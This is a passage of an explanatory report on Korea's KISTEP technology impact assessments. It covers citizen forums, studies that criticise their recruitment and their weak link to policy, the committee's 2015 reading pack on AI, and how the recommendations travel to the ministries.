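The 2020 forum had the same number of meetings as the 2008 jury, but over two months instead of two weekends. Members had more time to read and think between meetings, but had to commit for longer. The jury's selection process was stronger, and so was its record of opinions, because the vote on each proposal was public. The clearest addition to the format used from 2011 to 2014 was the role of forum representatives in the public debate. KISTEP may have changed the format since 2020.

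### The 2015 study and later practice

Kim and colleagues judged the forums by three common arguments for participation: that citizens have a democratic right to a say, that their involvement can restore trust in official decisions, and that their everyday experience adds knowledge that experts lack. They used a survey of 79 of the 80 people who took part from 2011 to 2014.

The survey showed how poorly known the system was. Thirty respondents had known nothing about technology impact assessment before joining, and another 21 had known only the name. Thirty-four respondents (43%) had heard about the forum from someone they knew. Official websites had been the most common source in 2011, but personal contacts overtook them in the later forums. Recruitment through acquaintances tends to produce a group with similar backgrounds, which weakens both the democratic argument and the argument from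 experience. A group in which half the members are students is unlikely to know much about, for example, caring for an elderly parent or running a small business.

Kim and colleagues proposed wider publicity, including in the media, a larger and more varied pool of candidates, and incentives to take part. In 2020 KISTEP and the ministry still recruited through their own websites, although the press also carried the invitation. Hwang does not mention payment or quotas, or give the members' ages and occupations. So there is no sign that the system had solved this problem by 2020, although the 2008 jury had already demonstrated a workable but more expensive method.

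Most respondents thought the assessment was fair. Kim and colleagues were cautious about this result because KISTEP tended to choose technologies without sharply opposed interests, and the scientists who briefed the forum usually worked in the field and stood to benefit from its development. Experts who could explain the risks properly were harder to find. People who have never heard the strongest case against a technology may well consider the process fair.

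Civic groups could have made that case, but they had seats on the expert committee instead. Many had wanted this kind of role. *과학기술정책과 시민참여* ("Science and technology policy and citizen participation") reports a 1997 survey of 177 civic groups by Lee Young-hee, a sociologist at the Catholic University of Korea. About 53% considered seats on government decision-making bodies the best form of participation. The expert committee seats gave the groups more direct access to the committee's report, but left the citizen forum without an obvious source of criticism.

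The study recommended making conflicting interests more visible to the forum and working with outside experts, as Denmark did. The 2008 jury had done much of this by hearing from experts who disagreed with each other. Hwang does not say who briefed the citizens in 2020, so it is unclear whether KISTEP followed the recommendation.

Kim and colleagues wanted a formal way for the forum's opinions to enter policy decisions, and their criticism still applied in 2020. Speaking at the public debate gave that year's representatives more visibility, and the ministry said it would take the discussion into account. But the procedure Hwang describes did not require the committee or the ministry to answer them.

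### Official and civic assessments compared

Civic organisations had been running their own assessments since 1998. Chang and Han compared these with the official ones in *Participatory Science and Technology Policy-Making in Korea*, a 2009 conference paper they later revised and published. They asked who takes part, who sets the agenda, at what stage the public becomes involved, and how much influence it has. Their summary rates three of these points and treats the agenda as part of timing.

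| Question | Official assessments | Assessments run by civic organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Middle: civic groups and lay people | High: lay people, on civil society's initiative |
| At what stage? | Low to middle: moving closer to the choice of technology | High: from the choice of technology onwards |
| With what influence on policy? | Low: unclear how the government uses the results | Low to middle: no formal link to policy, but considerable media coverage |

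The authors call their interpretation preliminary. They conducted only a limited number of interviews and did not examine meeting minutes in detail, so the ratings are informed judgements. The difference in influence is small and rests mainly on publicity, which may not change any decision.

The two categories also overlap. A government agency funded the 2004 conference on electricity policy, and the health ministry supported one in 2007 on transplanting animal organs into people. A civic organisation ran the 2008 jury as part of an official assessment. Civic organisers can also have a conflict of interest. Chang and Han point out that an organisation with a known position on a technology will face doubts about its neutrality, much as KISTEP does.

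Civic assessments had more effect on the official procedure than on technology policy. The Center held its 2004 conference partly to expose the lack of public participation in the official system, and two years later KISTEP adopted a similar format. However, Chang and Han considered the government's commitment to participation doubtful and tokenistic.

Liou reached a more favourable conclusion in 2009, recommending KISTEP's procedures as a model for Taiwan because they could make science policy more diverse and transparent. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Liou focused mainly on the system's rules and procedures, while Chang and Han asked whether participation changed policy.

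Like other critics, Chang and Han wanted an independent assessing body. They also recommended that the government publish whether and how it had used the public's views, but neither the law of 2026 nor the procedure reported for 2020 provides for this. They wanted public funding to help weaker social groups develop their own expertise, and participation early enough to question the goals of research. By 2005 civic groups had gained a role in choosing the technology, but lay people still joined later in the process. In 2020 the ministry chose precision medicine before it invited citizens to apply. They could discuss how to develop and regulate it, but the forum gave them no say in whether another technology needed assessment more urgently.

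## What the reports contain and what they change

KISTEP publishes a report at the end of each assessment, identified by the assessment year. The report's contents follow from the decree's list of effects and the order in which the committee works. Each report must describe the technology, examine its effects, include the citizens' views and recommend what the government should do.

### The parts of a report

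The description comes first because the rest of the report depends on how the committee defines the technology's scope. Hwangbo and Park list five features that researchers commonly find in new technologies: radical novelty, fast growth, coherence as a field, a marked impact, and uncertainty. Uncertainty is the difficult one for assessors because the newer the technology, the less they can say for certain about its state of development. Any mistake in the description carries over into the forecast of effects.

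The effects fall under the headings in the Act, which include the economy and the environment. Ko gives examples of benefits, such as new products and services that make life easier, and of harms, such as environmental damage, invasion of privacy and technological crime. The headings overlap. For example, a leak of genetic data, one of the worries in the 2020 assessment of precision medicine, is both an ethical and a social matter, and possibly an economic one for anyone buying insurance. The committee uses citizens' views only as reference material, so they have no fixed weight alongside this analysis.

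The recommendations follow from the effects. A planning study for the Korean system, which Kim and colleagues quote, defines the assessment as an attempt to analyse a technology's effects in advance and propose responses that minimise the bad ones and maximise the good ones. This definition suits the Framework Act, whose goals under Article 1 are national competitiveness and economic development. Under Article 2, innovation should be in harmony with the natural environment and with social and ethical values, but it should also drive the economy. Measures that help a technology develop safely fit these articles much better than advice not to pursue it.

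KISTEP assessed 14 technologies between 2003 and 2014, and most of the changes that Kim and colleagues record in those years concern public participation. They record one change in the analysis, singling out the 2008 assessment of pandemic response for trying to examine a range of social aspects, although the decree had required assessors to cover social effects from the start. This lends some support to the complaint that the pilot had focused too much on markets. From 2013 KISTEP assessed two technologies a year. Kim and colleagues do not say whether its staff or budget grew, so each report may have received less work. In 2020 the ministry announced a single technology.

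### What the committee read about AI in 2015

The assessment committee examined artificial intelligence in 2015 and held its first meeting of the year on 11 September. The 2008 plan called for the committee to form in early May. If the report was still due by December, the members had about three months to complete it.

The papers for that meeting include *인공지능 자료집* (2015) ("Artificial intelligence: collected materials"), a pack of ten reports and articles by outside bodies. They show where the committee started but contain none of its conclusions.

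| Publisher | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| LG Economic Research Institute | 3 (2012) | First steps in AI; the state of smart machines; the threat to the middle class from robots and AI |
| Korea Information Society Development Institute | 2 (2015) | AI and internet platforms; Japanese research and policy |
| Institute for Information and Communications Technology Promotion | 2 (2014, 2015) | AI assistants in robots and wearable devices; American research programmes |
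| National Information Society Agency | 1 (2010) | AI as the successor to the mobile internet |
| Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 1 (2014) | Big data and knowledge processing |
| Hyundai Research Institute | 1 (2014) | Promising AI industries |

Six of the ten papers came from public bodies concerned with information technology, and the other four from the research institutes of the LG and Hyundai business groups. None came from a civic group, a trade union or an institute for law or ethics. Only the LG paper on the middle class mentions a harm in its title, and it takes up 19 pages of a pack of more than 130. The cover describes the contents as "issue materials", so the members may have had other packs. If this was their main reading, they began with much more information about what AI could do for Korean industry than about who might suffer from it.

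In August 2010, the National Information Society Agency published *모바일시대를 넘어 AI시대로* ("Beyond the mobile age to the age of AI"). The agency argued that Korea needed a new source of competitive advantage because computers and networks had become too cheap and common to provide one. It expected AI to be that source.

The benefits it listed were mostly practical. Japanese engineers had developed traffic lights that measured traffic and sent the figures to the next junction. NASA was working on a system to advise air traffic controllers, which it hoped would cut delays by at least 20%. Researchers at the University of Southern California were testing a humanoid robot called Bandit as a companion for autistic children, on the theory that a predictable machine would upset them less than a person. The agency also included the World Future Society's forecasts for 2010 to 2025, among them robot doctors,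 cars that drive themselves once given a destination, and automated invention, in which a person supplies a rough outline and a machine works out the rest.

The paper gives little attention to harms, and discusses the dangers of AI mainly through six science-fiction films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. It lists among the benefits several things that an assessor would want to examine as risks. One is a surveillance camera that compares people's movements with rules set by its operator and raises an alarm. Another is MetaCarta, a program that American intelligence officers used to locate people using emails and web pages. The agency expected that anyone would one day be able to find anyone else this easily, from home or the office. It also expected people's "digital shadow", the information that builds up about them whether they like it or not, such as camera footage,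 to outgrow what they create on purpose. It concluded that computers would need to get better at interpreting data, but did not discuss whether anyone should be collecting it.

The paper recommended looking beyond the traditional idea of information technology, bringing in sociology, psychology, economics, law and politics, developing business uses in fields such as health and education, and investing steadily and boldly. It did not address any of these recommendations to a particular ministry. The agency was making a case for AI and, unlike the committee, had no duty to balance it.

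The forecasts of machine capabilities have held up fairly well. Phones now translate conversations, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and AI systems write working software from a short description, which comes close to the forecast of automated invention. Some dates were badly wrong. The paper reports an American order to make 30% of army vehicles unmanned by 2015, the year the committee met, but the army missed that target.

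The paper was a much poorer guide to lawmakers' later concerns. It does not cover hiring or lending, two of the high-impact fields in the AI Basic Act, and it describes robot doctors only as progress. The LG paper's subject, the effect on middle-class work, remains more relevant.

### From KISTEP to the ministries

A finished report must pass through several offices before it can affect a research programme. The table compares the procedure Ko described in 2003 with the steps on record.

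| Step | Required in 2003? | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| KISTEP delivers the results to the science ministry | Yes | Results of the pilot came out in April 2004 |
| The ministry reports them to the national science council | Yes | Done in July 2004 for the pilot; planned in 2020 for precision medicine |
| The ministry notifies the other ministries | Yes | Policy briefings in 2007 |
| Each ministry uses the results in its research plans or draws up measures against the harms | Yes | Roles divided among ministries in 2007; no details |
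| Someone checks that the ministries have done so | No | Ko noted the lack of a check in 2003 |

Delivery of the report to the council is the best-documented step and is easy to verify. Oh confirms that the pilot report reached the council, whose role has since passed to the National Science and Technology Advisory Council, but this does not show whether the report had any effect.

The 2007 assessment, on technologies for responding to climate change, comes closest to having documented follow-up. Kim and colleagues list "policy briefings and the like" and a division of roles by ministry as its distinguishing features. Some such coordination was needed because cutting fossil fuel use and adapting to a warmer climate involve several ministries. However, the entry is a single line in a table, so it is unclear which ministries took part, what each agreed to do, and whether the roles concerned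 the assessment itself or the action afterwards. Kim and colleagues list this as a feature of one year, which suggests that it was not routine.

The results could also reach the ministries informally through KISTEP's other work on research policy. In the summer of 2026, KISTEP posted notices about public hearings on the sixth science and technology basic plan and on an investment strategy for state research, both covering 2026 to 2030. Staff who know what an assessment found could raise it while working on documents like these, without waiting for the ministry to notify anyone. This may be the main benefit of giving KISTEP the task. However, it would leave little trace, so an outsider could not tell whether the advice had been followed or never read.

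### Looking for effects on policy

A policy that follows an assessment on the same subject may have nothing to do with it. For example, the committee began its work on AI in September 2015, and the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. In between, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in Seoul in March 2016, and chatbots later came into general use. Lawmakers had plenty of reasons to regulate AI that did not depend on a KISTEP report. Showing that the assessment influenced the law would require a bill, a ministry plan or meeting minutes that cited it.

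By contrast, an advisory process produced a draft of the law on bioethics. Lee Eun-kyung describes a public hearing on 22 May 2001 at which a commission of scientists, religious representatives, ethicists and civic groups presented the outline of a bioethics act after several rounds of discussion. The act would have strictly limited cloning research and allowed some research on human embryos. Lee considered this the first time such a range of outside experts had an official voice in setting the direction of an important science policy. The draft still had to pass through the ministries and the National Assembly, but anyone could later compare it with the law to see what had been kept.

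Most assessment findings are too vague to compare with later actions. The 2020 assessment of precision medicine, for example, called for more cooperation, and almost any later meeting could count as carrying that out. The 2008 citizens' jury made a more specific request, for a stockpile of treatment drugs of a stated size. A later stockpile of that size would not show that the jury had influenced anyone, but a researcher would know what to look for in the health ministry's papers.

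Neither Kim and colleagues nor Hwangbo and Park traced a recommendation into a budget or asked officials whether they had read a report, so their surveys do not document the effect on policy. The "low" rating from Chang and Han was a preliminary judgement. Researchers could study the effect better by listing the recommendations of several reports, identifying the ministry responsible for each and searching that ministry's plans for the following years. They could then interview the officials concerned to separate real influence from coincidence.

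### Advice that binds no one

The assessment's recommendations are often general, and no ministry has to adopt them. The decree requires a ministry to use the results or plan measures of its own, so it can choose the parts it likes. Vague recommendations make this easier, because the ministry can present work already under way as its response.

Defenders can reply that an assessment is supposed to inform people, and that influencing policy is only one of its uses. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that gives technology assessment three functions: to analyse a technology and its alternatives, to put new questions on the policy agenda, and to inform the public and encourage debate. Their conclusion stresses debate because an assessment can help people see what stake they have in a technology. Kang and colleagues go further and find it too narrow to define assessment as one body's task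 of increasing a technology's good effects and reducing its bad ones. They describe a broader concept of assessment as a scientific, two-way process of communication that helps the public and politicians form their views. A report could meet that standard without changing how money is spent.

This is a reasonable account of what assessment is for, but the reports can inform only people who know about them. Most forum members had known little or nothing about the system before they joined, and the wider public probably knew even less. More recent evidence is slight. As of 2026, KISTEP's English home page lists four publication series, including one on ten emerging technologies, but not the assessments. That page is for foreign readers, so it is little guide to how well the reports circulate in Korea.

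An assessment meant to inform people can also end up reassuring them. Kim and colleagues cite the Korean scholar Park Hee-je, who wrote in 2006 that the value of an assessment lies in admitting a technology's harms and making the state's response clear, but warned that officials could misuse it to weaken resistance to new technology. A report that gives only the committee's agreed position makes such misuse easier.

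The aim of informing the public does not release the ministries from their duty under the decree. The government could answer much of the criticism without making any recommendation binding, by publishing each one with the name of the ministry responsible and, a year or two later, publishing that ministry's account of what it had done.
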